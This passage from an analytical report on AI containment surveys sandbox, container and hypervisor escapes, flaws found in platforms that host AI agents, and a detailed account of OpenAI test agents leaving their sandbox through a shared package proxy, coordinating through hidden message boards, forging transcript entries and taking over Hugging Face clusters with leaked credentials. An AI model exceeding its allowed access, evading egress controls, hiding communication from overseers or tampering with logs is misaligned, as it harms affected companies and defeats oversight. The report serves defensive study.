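Flaws in the toolkit, like those in runC, count as flaws in the isolation boundary, because the toolkit sets up the container's connection to the host and a flaw in it lets code cross the boundary directly. Someone could argue that the toolkit belongs to the management layer instead, since it also configures workloads.

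### VMware's hypervisor, 2025

Attackers have also escaped from virtual machines. In March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, disclosed three flaws in its virtualisation products, including ESXi, a hypervisor that many companies run in their own data centres. Two let an attacker write to memory that should have been out of reach, and the third leaked memory. Together they could let someone with administrator rights inside a virtual machine take over the hypervisor and every other virtual machine on the host. The most serious flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft had reported the flaws, and Broadcom had information suggesting that attackers were already using them.

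In January 2026, the security company Huntress described an intrusion in which such an attack was one step. The intruders probably got in through a compromised remote-access device, and they used an administrator's account to move around the network. They then ran a set of tools for escaping to ESXi, which apparently used the three flaws. Traces in the tools suggested that somebody had been developing them since February 2024, more than a year before Broadcom's disclosure. Huntress stopped the intruders before they could encrypt the victim's data for ransom, which it thought was their plan.

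In that intrusion, the attackers misused an account first and then broke the isolation boundary, the reverse of the order in Azurescape. The case therefore fits the claim about entry, but it also shows that intruders who already hold an administrator's account may still have reason to exploit a hypervisor flaw.

Other criminals have taken over ESXi without escaping from a virtual machine. In July 2024 Microsoft reported that ransomware groups were gaining full control of ESXi servers through a flaw in how the servers recognised administrators from a company's identity system. This management failure had much the same result for the virtual machines on the server as an escape would have had.

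### Processors since Spectre and Meltdown

Containers and virtual machines both rely on the processor to keep one program's memory private from another's. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two classes of flaw that undermine this protection. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions come next and runs them early. It discards the results of wrong guesses, but the discarded work affects which data the processor can fetch quickly. By timing these fetches, a program can infer data it has no permission to read. Lampson's covert channels work in a similar way.

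Meltdown mainly affected Intel's processors and let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory. Spectre affected almost all modern processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, and is harder to exploit but also harder to fix. Researchers have kept finding related flaws. Foreshadow, also from 2018, could let one virtual machine read another's data on the same Intel processor. VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in September 2025, let a virtual machine read memory from the host program running it. It worked on several generations of AMD processors and some older Intel ones. Software updates can block many of these leaks, though some updates slow the machine down.

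Investigators have not publicly linked a real breach to any of these flaws. This is weak evidence that nobody has used them, because reading memory in this way leaves little trace in ordinary logs. Another possible explanation is that criminals have easier ways to steal data.

An agent that exploited one of these flaws would gain information but not control, and its code would still be inside the sandbox. To get out, it would have to read something it could use, such as a password or key. So even a failure in the processor would do most of its harm through a stolen credential, as expected under the damage claim.

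### AI agents and virtual machines in 2026

In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI reported that they had got Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with files on a user's computer, to escape its virtual machine. The agent was in a Linux virtual machine on a Mac, according to SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*. Once out, it could reach login keys and cloud credentials on the Mac. *Researchers Walk an AI Agent Out of Its Sandbox* (2026) reports that the researchers had given the agent access to a single folder, but it read and wrote files well outside that folder without triggering a permission request. The researchers had set out to show that the escape was possible, so this is not a case of an agent leaving on its own initiative.

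SC Media UK calls the Linux flaw a zero-day but notes that the kernel's developers had fixed it in mid-June. By the time of the report, the people at risk were those whose software lacked the fix. Anthropic has since reportedly made the agent run in the cloud by default, so only people who still run it on their own machines remain exposed.

It is also unclear how far the hypervisor failed. The escape combined the kernel flaw with four gaps in the product's design. A Mac does not run the Linux kernel, so the flawed kernel must have been the one inside the virtual machine. After taking over that kernel, the agent should still have been confined by the hypervisor, and the design gaps presumably provided the rest of the way out. If so, the first code is a defeated isolation boundary, because the agent exploited a flaw in the inner barrier, but the second may be a boundary left open.

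Januscape, a flaw disclosed the same month, was in KVM, the part of Linux that acts as a hypervisor. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) explains that it let a virtual machine gain full control of its host on AMD and Intel processors. Firecracker microVMs also run on KVM, so simulating only a few devices cannot protect them from every flaw of this kind.

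The clearest evidence that AI can escape a virtual machine comes from a test in August. An engineer at Trail of Bits, a security company, asked OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from the type of virtual machine the engineer normally used as a sandbox. According to Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), the model worked for hours without help and escaped three times, first through recently published flaws, then through published flaws whose fixes had not yet reached users, and finally through zero-days in the latest code. Only the first escape might have been prevented by installing available updates.

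*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain an AI agent, because even an innocuous feature like a display gives the agent more to attack. This agrees with Colp and colleagues' finding that most of Xen's flaws were in simulated or shared devices. A microVM has few such devices, so the Trail of Bits result may not apply to it. In AISI's SandboxEscapeBench, models escaped through misconfigurations, so it is weaker evidence against the boundaries themselves.

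### Sandboxes built for AI agents

In October 2026 the security startup AIR disclosed a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used sandbox designed for agents' code. Its network filter is supposed to let an agent contact only approved servers. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that an agent could get an approved server to pass data on to an unapproved one, so the sandbox never contacted the second server itself. Vercel had not found a fix when AIR published. AIR knew of no attack using the flaw but could not rule one out, since the flaw seemed to have existed for a long time.

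The Vercel flaw counts as a defeated isolation boundary because the filter was on and correctly configured. Data that the agent's code could read would have left the sandbox, but the code itself would not. The leak could still be serious if the sandbox held a credential.

Terrarium, a sandbox from the AI company Cohere, had a more direct flaw that could let code take full control of its container and possibly reach the host, according to Claw Times' *Cohere Terrarium Sandbox Escape (CVE-2026-5752, CVSS 9.3) Enables Root Code Execution*. When the flaw became public in April 2026, Cohere no longer maintained the project, and CERT/CC could not arrange a fix with the company. Few developers seem to have used Terrarium, so the case is mainly a warning that a sandbox can remain available after its developer stops maintaining it.

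Other reported "sandbox escapes" did not involve a broken sandbox. In July 2026 Pillar Security published seven findings about coding agents from Cursor, OpenAI and Google. Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, points out that in five of the seven, the agent stayed in the sandbox and wrote or changed something in the project it was working on, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on it. That program had the user's full authority but took instructions from the agent, which is known as a confused deputy problem.

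One of Pillar's other two findings used an exposed Docker socket, which counts as misuse of a management component. The other involved a sandbox whose rules allowed everything by default, which counts as a boundary left open. The remaining five are harder to classify because some of the programs that acted for the agent were part of the product that managed it and others were ordinary developer tools. But a stronger barrier around the agent's own code would not have stopped those five, since the agent was allowed to edit the project.

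The companies disagreed about how serious the findings were. Cursor fixed the ones that affected it. OpenAI fixed one flaw but treated the Docker socket report as informational, and Google considered both reports about its Antigravity product hard to exploit.

### More flaws, but a similar share exploited

AI has also helped people find flaws faster in software generally. By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws recorded in 2026, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), while another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. The pace is still rising, and Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 17,004 flaws for October 2026, four times as many as in October 2025.

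*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the new flaws with AI's help. This is an estimate, because few public records show how a flaw was found. In its report on the first half of 2026, VulnCheck could attribute only 1,061 flaws to AI. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had used 14 of these, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws.

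By VulnCheck's count, that overall rate has stayed at about 1.4%, or 1,363 exploited flaws by mid-November. Because the total number of flaws has grown so much, a steady rate still means many more exploited flaws. Cisco Talos, the security research unit of the network equipment maker Cisco, found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws rose only 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). On those figures, the exploited share fell by about a third. The two lists differ in what they include, but both show the number of exploited flaws rising.

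Attackers are also exploiting published flaws sooner. The median time from publication to first known use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Greig reports in *Google* (2026) that Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly to study published fixes and turn them into attacks, rather than to discover zero-days.

These totals cover all software, and isolation boundaries make up a small part of them. Of nearly 500 exploited flaws that VulnCheck recorded in the first half of 2026, 163 were in website content management systems, 68 in network edge devices and 44 in operating systems. This pattern reflects what outsiders can reach. A hypervisor is rarely exposed to the internet, so most criminals have little use for a flaw in one until they are already inside. The first zero-day attack that Google believes criminals developed with AI fits this pattern. According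 to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*, it was designed to get past the login protection of a system administration tool, which is a management component.

### Are boundary failures still rare?

People expected boundary failures to be rare partly because escapes were expensive to find. Finding a new escape from a well-maintained hypervisor took experts a long time, and Google's $250,000 payment for Januscape gives an idea of what one was worth. A criminal who can buy a stolen password has no reason to spend that much. If a model can find an escape in hours, escapes become much cheaper.

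Hypervisor escapes are also scarce in past breaches partly because criminals had easier targets. A criminal can choose among thousands of companies and attack whichever has left a console open. A contained agent starts behind one particular boundary, and if its operator has removed the stray credentials and exposed sockets, a flaw in that boundary may be the only way out. Criminals' preference for easier targets offers no protection against such an agent. Where an easier route does exist, an agent may well take it, as the agent that Sysdig studied did when it used the Docker socket.

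Faster discovery also helps defenders, provided they install the fixes. Suppose two flaws that allow escape from a particular sandbox become public each year, and its operator takes 14 days to install each update. The sandbox is then open to a published attack for 28 days a year, assuming the periods don't overlap. If AI raises the number of flaws to eight, the exposure rises to 112 days. Cutting the delay to three days would reduce it to 24 days, slightly less than the original 28. A CISA directive from June 2026 already requires US federal agencies to install fixes within three days in the most urgent cases.

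This calculation covers only published flaws with available fixes. In two of the three Trail of Bits escapes, the operator had no ready-made update to install. Against an agent that can escape through such flaws, an operator needs a boundary with fewer flaws, or a second boundary of a different kind behind the first.

It is uncertain whether the supply of flaws will run low. Cisco Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has searched through old code. A small hypervisor should reach that point sooner than a general-purpose kernel, provided its developers don't keep adding features. Disclosures in VMware's products showed little sign of leveling off by May 2026, when they were up 181% on the year before (Garrity, 2026, *The First CVE Wave*). The increase could mean that the products were getting safer as researchers found and reported old mistakes, or that they contained many more mistakes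 than anyone had thought.

The old assumption is therefore weakest when an agent that is good at hacking runs inside an ordinary container or a general-purpose virtual machine, the boundaries AI developers use most. It remains more plausible for a microVM that has few devices and is updated promptly, though Januscape shows that even this design depends on a large and complicated kernel.

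## What did security researchers find in platforms that host AI models and agents?

Companies that host AI models and agents run code from strangers, because a model file or an agent's tool can contain any program. Researchers can sign up as ordinary customers, run their own code and see what it can reach. This is close to a direct test of containment, because they start inside the sandbox, as a contained agent does. They usually gained further access through credentials, shared services or missing restrictions, but at two companies the container itself failed.

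### Hugging Face, 2024

Hugging Face lets anyone upload a model and try it on the company's machines. Many models use a file format called pickle, which can run code when the file is loaded. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and labelled dangerous ones, but still ran them because so many developers used the format. Wiz put its own code in a private model and uploaded it, and Hugging Face ran the model in a pod on a Kubernetes cluster in Amazon's cloud.

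The pod could request its node's credentials from the node's metadata service. Wiz calls this a common misconfiguration or insecure default. Wiz used the credentials to read Secrets that would have let it move through the cluster, and its record of the incident lists other customers' models, datasets and hosted applications as within reach. Wiz's introduction mentions "container escape techniques", but its detailed account describes no flaw in the container. The attack counts as misuse of a management component, like an attack through an exposed Docker socket. A network rule of the kind METR applies to its sandboxes would have prevented it.

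Wiz also tested Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting customers' applications. It found the running application well isolated, so it tried the earlier build step. The build process stored its output in an image registry shared with other customers, and loose permissions would have let Wiz replace their images. Every build had to use this supporting service, and Hugging Face started applications from the images stored there, so anyone who could overwrite them could choose what other customers' applications ran.

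Hugging Face said it had fixed all the issues and better isolated the areas where models run, though it kept accepting pickle files. These fixes came two years before OpenAI's test agents got into its production systems.

### Two routes to the same data at Replicate

Replicate also runs models that customers upload. In Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* (2024), the researchers had full control inside their own container, but they could not easily break out of it and had no Kubernetes credentials. However, their container shared a network with another container in the same pod and had enough network privileges to read and alter that container's traffic.

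The neighbour had an open, unencrypted connection to a queue that passed customers' requests to models. Wiz did not have the queue's password, but it could insert commands into a connection that was already logged in. To avoid touching anyone else's data, Wiz intercepted a request from another of its own accounts, and was able to read the prompt and change the answer. An attacker could have done the same to any customer.

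Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024. Replicate had a full mitigation in place within 24 hours, according to nickstenning's post on the company's blog, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*. The company encrypted all internal traffic and removed some network privileges from the models' containers.

*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes how Wiz later reached the same queue by escaping the container through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw it had disclosed in September 2024. Once Wiz could read the host's files, it found the queue's password, which again put customers' prompts and answers within reach. Encrypting the traffic could not protect it from someone who had the password.

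The same flaw allowed an escape at DigitalOcean, another cloud company. The host held powerful credentials for a Kubernetes cluster of more than 700 machines, which gave access to customers' models, source code and secrets. Like Azurescape, both escapes are evidence against the entry claim but support the damage claim. Ben-Sasson and Riancho recommend virtual machines or gVisor because they think containers should not be the only barrier.

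At Replicate, fixing one layer would have left the other route open, but limiting what a single connection to the queue could read would have reduced the damage from both routes.

### SAP AI Core, 2024

SAP AI Core lets companies train and run models on SAP's machines. In *SAPwned* (2024), Wiz started with a customer account that had basic permissions and could run code in a pod. A network filter beside the container blocked that code from reaching SAP's internal network. SAP's admission rules stopped customers from requesting the most dangerous settings, such as running as root, but did not block two others. Wiz requested these two settings, which let it obtain the filter's access token and run its code under an identity that the filter exempted.

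The internal network turned out to have little protection of its own:

- A logging service revealed the cloud keys for its log storage.
- Six file stores, which required no login, held customers' code and training data.
- A deployment server, also without a login, revealed keys to SAP's software stores and let Wiz start a pod with administrator rights over the whole cluster.

With administrator access, Wiz could have read other customers' models and stored credentials, including keys to their accounts with other cloud companies. It checked this by retrieving the keys its own account had stored.

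SAP fixed the first flaw about three weeks after Wiz reported it. Twelve days later Wiz bypassed the fix using two new flaws, and SAP did not finish the repairs until May 2024. Wiz thought the incident might have been minor if internal services had been better protected. The case has two codes. The first is a defeated management component, because the admission rules let a customer obtain an exemption from a filter that otherwise worked. The second is for misuse of the deployment server.

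Wiz describes the problems at all three companies as failures of tenant isolation, the separation between customers. Both layers help keep customers apart, so the term could refer to a failure in either one.

An attacker may not need access to the victim's account. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* found that an attacker with only their own Google Cloud project could have hijacked another customer's upload to Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI models. The upload software used a predictable storage name and did not check who owned the storage. The attacker could have substituted a malicious model and run code on the infrastructure that served the victim's models. Google has fixed the flaw.

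### Credentials and permissions in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon released a preview of Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for building and running AI agents, in July 2025. It runs each session in its own Firecracker microVM. One of its tools, Code Interpreter, runs code that agents write. The security company BeyondTrust (2026) praised the microVMs as stronger than what some competitors offer. BeyondTrust, Unit 42 and the cloud security company Sonrai Security all found weaknesses in AgentCore, but none reported breaking out of a microVM or trying to.

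An operator can give Amazon's Code Interpreter a role that lets it use other Amazon services. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* (2025) pointed out that anyone with permission to run code in the interpreter could also use that role, even if their own account had far fewer permissions. The interpreter was therefore a confused deputy, and operators could not attach a list of permitted users to it. Amazon logged its use only if operators switched on extra, paid logging.

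Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* (2025) tested whether the interpreter's sandbox mode, which restricts network access, solved the problem. Code in the sandbox could still read the role's credentials from the microVM's metadata service and return them as output. Someone outside the sandbox could then use those credentials to access services that the sandbox could not reach. Amazon rejected requests that contained certain text, but Sonrai easily disguised that text in its requests.

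Amazon replied that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for limiting each role's permissions. It also published new guidance on credentials. Its position is partly reasonable, because code allowed to use a role can always misuse that role's permissions. But the code does not need to hold the credential. A proxy outside the sandbox could add it to requests, as Anthropic recommends, or the agent could call a fixed function that performs only approved operations, as Sonrai suggests.

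Many customers would have had broader roles than they realised. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a starter toolkit that creates roles automatically, a feature it advertises as "Instant Setup". Unit 42 found that these roles applied across a customer's whole Amazon account, which it called "Agent God Mode". An intruder who took over one agent could download other agents' software, read and alter their memories, and run code in interpreters with greater privileges.

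Amazon added a warning that the default roles are for development and testing, and told Unit 42 that they "should never be used in a production system". It apparently did not change the roles, since Torkura (2026), in *AgentCore or AgentSore*, reported in June that the toolkit still came with an overly permissive default role.

Unit 42 found that Amazon's metadata service answered requests without a session token, which left agents exposed to server-side request forgery. Amazon has required the token for agents deployed since 14 February 2026. This makes such forgery harder, but code inside the microVM can still access the service by requesting a token itself.

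BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* (2026) describes another way to reach these credentials. Anyone with a single permission can run commands as root in an agent's microVM, bypassing the model and its safeguards, and read the role's credentials there. Amazon's standard audit log omits these commands by default. A separate log records them for agents, but operators have to set up the equivalent for Code Interpreter themselves.

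### How Amazon changed its mind about the sandbox's network

BeyondTrust found that code in Amazon's sandbox mode could still look up website addresses by name, although Amazon had described the mode as "complete isolation with no external access". These lookups eventually reach a server run by the owner of the name, so code can hide data in the names it looks up and receive instructions in the replies. With a sufficiently powerful role, BeyondTrust could control the sandbox from outside and copy files from a customer's storage. Unit 42 found the same weakness and reported it to Amazon in November 2025.

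BeyondTrust had reported it on 1 September. Amazon deployed a fix on 1 November but had withdrawn it by the 17th, citing "other factors". In December it decided to change the documentation instead, saying the sandbox needed name lookups to reach Amazon's storage service. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026. Amazon closed the route 30 days later, so reports that it never fixed the problem are out of date.

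Sonrai Security's *Global S3* (2026) confirmed the fix but found another route through the storage service. Sandboxed code could read and write files in storage belonging to outsiders, even if the operator had given it no role. Amazon allows this by design. Sonrai acknowledges that Amazon cannot know which storage each customer needs, and that a stricter rule could break legitimate work. Customers who need tighter control can put the interpreter on a private network and write the rules themselves, but this takes more effort than choosing sandbox mode.

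The network weakness is coded as a boundary left open by choice, because Amazon knew that lookups worked and chose to keep them for several months. The severity of the weakness depended mostly on the role.

### IBM's penetration tests

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two that IBM Research carried out in 2025 on proprietary agent products. The researchers wanted to know whether stricter reviews had made such products safer than open-source agents. For one product, the testers saw the code and infrastructure plans and worked on a separate copy to avoid disrupting customers.

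That product was an assistant that proposed fixes for bugs reported on GitHub. Anyone who could report a bug could hide instructions in the text where a human reader would not see them. If the project's owner then asked the assistant to look at the report, the assistant could run the attacker's commands. The developers had allowed only certain commands, but some of these could start others that were not allowed. The container let the testers connect to an outside server, and it could reach internal storage with copies of other customers' projects.

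The other product let users design their own agents and run any code. Its containers placed no limit on outgoing traffic, filtered few requests to the kernel, and held leftover certificates and internal addresses. Files survived from one session to the next, so one user might have found another's data. When the testers asked the model to write code that would open an outbound connection, it identified the code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway.

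The bug-fixing assistant's developers had assumed that a cloud environment that already ran ordinary applications would be safe for agents. The environment's monitoring did not flag the attack because the activity came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address. This supports the detection claim, but the attack was only a test, so it cannot show how long a real intrusion would have gone unnoticed.

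Under the coding rule, the first failure in both products counts as a boundary left open by configuration. Neither test required a flaw in the container software, but better sandboxing would still have made a large difference. Eykholt and colleagues recommend restricting outgoing traffic, removing leftover secrets and giving the code fewer privileges. They also found that, as of February 2026, the main session of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, ran outside any sandbox by default. An agent in that session could in theory change its own security settings.

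### The layer at fault in each study

| Target | First failure | What extended the access |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, running models | Management component misused (metadata service) | Management component misused (node's credentials) |
| Hugging Face, building applications | Supporting service misused (image registry) | No further step |
| Replicate, through the network | Boundary left open (shared network) | Management component misused (request queue) |
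| Replicate, through the container | Isolation boundary defeated | Management component misused (queue's password) |
| DigitalOcean | Isolation boundary defeated | Management component misused (cluster credentials) |
| SAP AI Core | Management component defeated (admission rules) | Management component misused (deployment server) |
| Google Vertex AI | Management component defeated (upload software) | No further step |
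| AgentCore, sandbox network | Boundary left open (name lookups) | Management component misused (role's credentials) |
| AgentCore, default roles | Management component misused (role's permissions) | Management component misused (same role) |
| IBM test, bug-fixing assistant | Boundary left open (outgoing traffic) | Boundary left open (internal storage) |
| IBM test, agent design platform | Boundary left open (outgoing traffic) | No further step shown |

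A management component failed first in four of the 11 rows, or five if the image registry counts as one, which is weak support for the entry claim. The damage claim has stronger support, since a management component extended the access in seven of the eight rows that include a further step. But the rows are not independent, because six come from Wiz and two concern AgentCore.

The researchers' methods also affected which layer they found at fault. Wiz had encountered Amazon's managed Kubernetes service so often that it kept a playbook of common misconfigurations, which it followed at Hugging Face. A team that starts with a list of management mistakes will tend to find one before it has seriously tested the container. This can be misleading, as it was at Replicate, where Wiz did not break the container in its first study but did so later.

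Researchers also stop early to avoid harming customers. Wiz demonstrated the flaws at Replicate and SAP using its own accounts, so the number of customers at risk is inferred from the permissions it gained. A criminal might have gone further, or set off an alarm while copying data in bulk.

Researchers rarely publish blog posts about platforms that withstood their attacks. The isolation of running applications on Hugging Face Spaces is documented only because Wiz found a weakness elsewhere in the service. Several of the security companies also sell products that find excessive permissions or misconfigured clouds, which gives them a commercial reason to look for such problems. IBM's team tests systems regularly, but its paper covers only two tests. For a fairer comparison, researchers would choose the platforms in advance, give separate teams equal time to attack each layer, and publish failed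 attempts too.

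## What failed when OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face?

The agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 started inside a sandbox and ended up with administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face. They left OpenAI's network through a shared package proxy, and most of what they did afterwards depended on leaked or stolen credentials. Security researchers who break into AI platforms usually stop earlier, once they can show that other customers' data is within reach.

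The Hugging Face incident is the best documented failure of AI containment so far, though each account covers only part of it. OpenAI's technical report is the main source on OpenAI's own controls. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate the key findings. Hugging Face separately reconstructed the intrusion into its systems. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed about 1,300 transcripts on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, so their review can't confirm OpenAI's account of which controls failed.

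### The intended design

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must write a working attack. To prove the attack works, the agent retrieves a "flag", a piece of data that the program protects. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale.

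Each agent worked in its own container, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. Agents often need to install software, but OpenAI did not want them to contact public package sites directly, so they requested packages through a proxy. The proxy was JFrog's Artifactory, and OpenAI ran its own copy inside the research environment. Many workloads logged in to it with the same credential. Some workloads could also read web pages through a filtered cache.

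Every agent could reach the Artifactory proxy, which could reach the internet. Agents could also write to the proxy, so agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from each other might have been able to communicate through it. This sharing went against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism. Under Lampson's rule, OpenAI had to trust the proxy as much as it trusted the sandbox.

### Messages in the proxy

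The trouble began in training, two months before the intrusion. On 8 May, an agent needed online files it could not reach to complete a spreadsheet. It tried to get online through Artifactory by server-side request forgery, which failed but left a file behind. On 12 May, another agent lacked a file it needed and left a note in Artifactory asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The agents posted these notes with the credential OpenAI had given them, without exploiting a flaw.

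By 26 May, agents had made the request forgery work and were using Artifactory to reach the internet, helped partly by information from the board. An internal OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time, but both continued in June.

Also on 26 May, agents with permission to read the web through the cache found six leaked Hugging Face tokens and used them to set up a relay on Hugging Face's own hosting service. Agents had therefore already used strangers' Hugging Face credentials, in unrelated work, six weeks before the July intrusion, though OpenAI found no link between the two incidents.

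On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took over Artifactory. A flaw in how Artifactory renewed access tokens let them turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. They created a permanent account and installed add-ons that ran their commands inside the service.

### An alert, an outage and a restart

A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June because something was scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

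This alarm does not fit easily into Charnock and colleagues' list of ways monitoring can fail. The tool covered the activity and correctly raised an alarm, and people reviewed it promptly, but they misjudged what it meant. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so signs of hacking may have looked normal.

The agents continued for another week, until their traffic made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. The next day responders found the unauthorised account and the add-ons. They took the service offline and built a new copy. They also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the kinds of request agents could make. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the message board was.

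These repairs dealt with the flaw that responders had found, but every agent could still reach one service that could reach the internet. Three attempts to contact outside addresses through the new copy failed on 6 July. An attempt at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart, succeeded through a different flaw that JFrog did not know about.

Rebuilding Artifactory had erased the old messages, but the research model retained what it had learned when OpenAI trained it during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access existed. Later on 8 July, its agents found a new way to leave messages, in folder names. Wijk and colleagues found that 53 agents posted more than 1,100 messages within three hours of the first message on the main board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

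### How agents got past the outbound controls on 9 July

On 9 July an agent gained root access on the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. Later that night a second agent independently did the same. It then tried to contact the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent got around them by exploiting Artifactory.

The refusal shows that the outbound controls still worked after the inner barrier failed. OpenAI presumably enforced them from outside the virtual machine, where the agent could not change them even with root access. But the controls had to allow traffic to Artifactory, which could forward requests to the wider internet. METR's manual warns of the same weakness in its own egress rules.

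OpenAI's table shows agents online through Artifactory on 8 July, the day before any agent had root on the virtual machine. This order of events does not support describing the sandbox escape on 9 July as the cause of the internet connection. Root access was not necessary for getting out, and it was not sufficient either, since the agent that had it was still refused until it used the proxy. Root access might have made the second agent's attack on Artifactory easier, but OpenAI does not discuss this.

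The hypervisor may also have worked as intended, since an agent with root on a virtual machine has escaped its container but is still inside the virtual machine. OpenAI does not name the flaw that gave the agents root, so the cause could have been a bug in the container's isolation or an insecure setting.

The one serious consequence of escaping the container was that some transcripts became unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents left their containers and interfered with the system that ran their commands, so a transcript could show one command when another had run. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained such false entries. All the examples found were small, obvious tests, and the same transcripts showed the preparation for them, but the investigators could not rule out subtler cases.

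OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless the graders and monitors use a different log. Either way, part of the management layer's evidence depended on the container for protection, so a stronger container would have been useful even though it would not have kept the agents offline.

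### From leaked tokens to Hugging Face's clusters

The agents needed a more convenient base than a package proxy. On 9 July they found an application for CyberGym, a similar hacking benchmark. A customer of the cloud company Modal had put the application online without a login. The agents exploited it and gained root access inside the customer's container. Modal says the attack did not compromise its platform or its isolation between customers.

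On 10 July an agent found 14 leaked Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The tokens let agents upload files, and early on 11 July an agent used this access to upload a dataset that exploited a file-disclosure flaw. When Hugging Face's software processed the dataset, it returned private files from the machine it was running on, including production credentials.

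That afternoon, agents exploited a template injection, a flaw that makes a program treat outside text as instructions. This let them run commands on a Hugging Face worker, one of the programs that process datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes this processing pipeline as the place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed", because it must accept files from strangers.

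From there the intrusion resembled the earlier attacks on Kubernetes clusters. One worker's service account could read a credential for the tool that managed access to Hugging Face's clusters. Agents used that credential to list about 54 clusters or other Kubernetes destinations, and gained administrator-equivalent access to one cluster. Other agents used a worker's permissions to enter a privileged workload and take control of the node it ran on. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in a single pod to having administrator or host-level access across several clusters.

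The agents also took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories, messaging system and private network. They used the network credential to connect their outside base to Hugging Face's internal network, which gave them access to private source code. They downloaded four private repositories. One agent edited a private repository and triggered its automated tests, but nobody merged or released the change.

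Narrow permissions did stop one agent. A GPT-5.6 agent on another worker obtained the node's temporary credentials from the metadata service, but those credentials let it read only that node and its own pod, and Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for Secrets. In 2024, Wiz was able to read Secrets at Hugging Face with a node's credentials. The clusters may not be comparable, but the difference suggests that least privilege worked where Hugging Face had applied it.

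*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to that summary, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. The agents ran code on 41 production workers, but the only customer content they read was five datasets that seemed to relate to ExploitGym or CyberGym. Their access would have allowed much more, so their narrow aims probably limited the harm more than Hugging Face's controls did.

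### The attack on OpenAI's own cloud

On 13 July the agents attacked Artifactory again. They exploited a deserialisation flaw, in which a program unpacks outside data unsafely, and stole the key Artifactory used to sign its access tokens. They could then create their own credentials, as Storm-0558 did with Microsoft's key. On 19 July agents running on a different internal model found the key material in a readable part of the proxy's storage and made themselves administrators again.

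On the same day, agents inside one of Artifactory's containers used a published flaw in the Linux kernel to gain root on the worker node that hosted it. Agents also gained full control of a Kubernetes cluster and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential store, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. They created load balancers, which direct traffic to servers, and may have exposed a small part of the internal infrastructure to the internet.

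OpenAI's narrative puts the kernel flaw before the wider access, but its table of events shows that the agents read the secrets at 14:43 UTC and gained root on the node at 15:59. Some of the cloud access may therefore not have depended on the kernel flaw. OpenAI also says that the attacks on its own infrastructure did not contribute to the intrusion at Hugging Face, so the events of 19 July are better treated as a separate case.

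### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Activity had already fallen by then. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same time, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that an outside process ended them.

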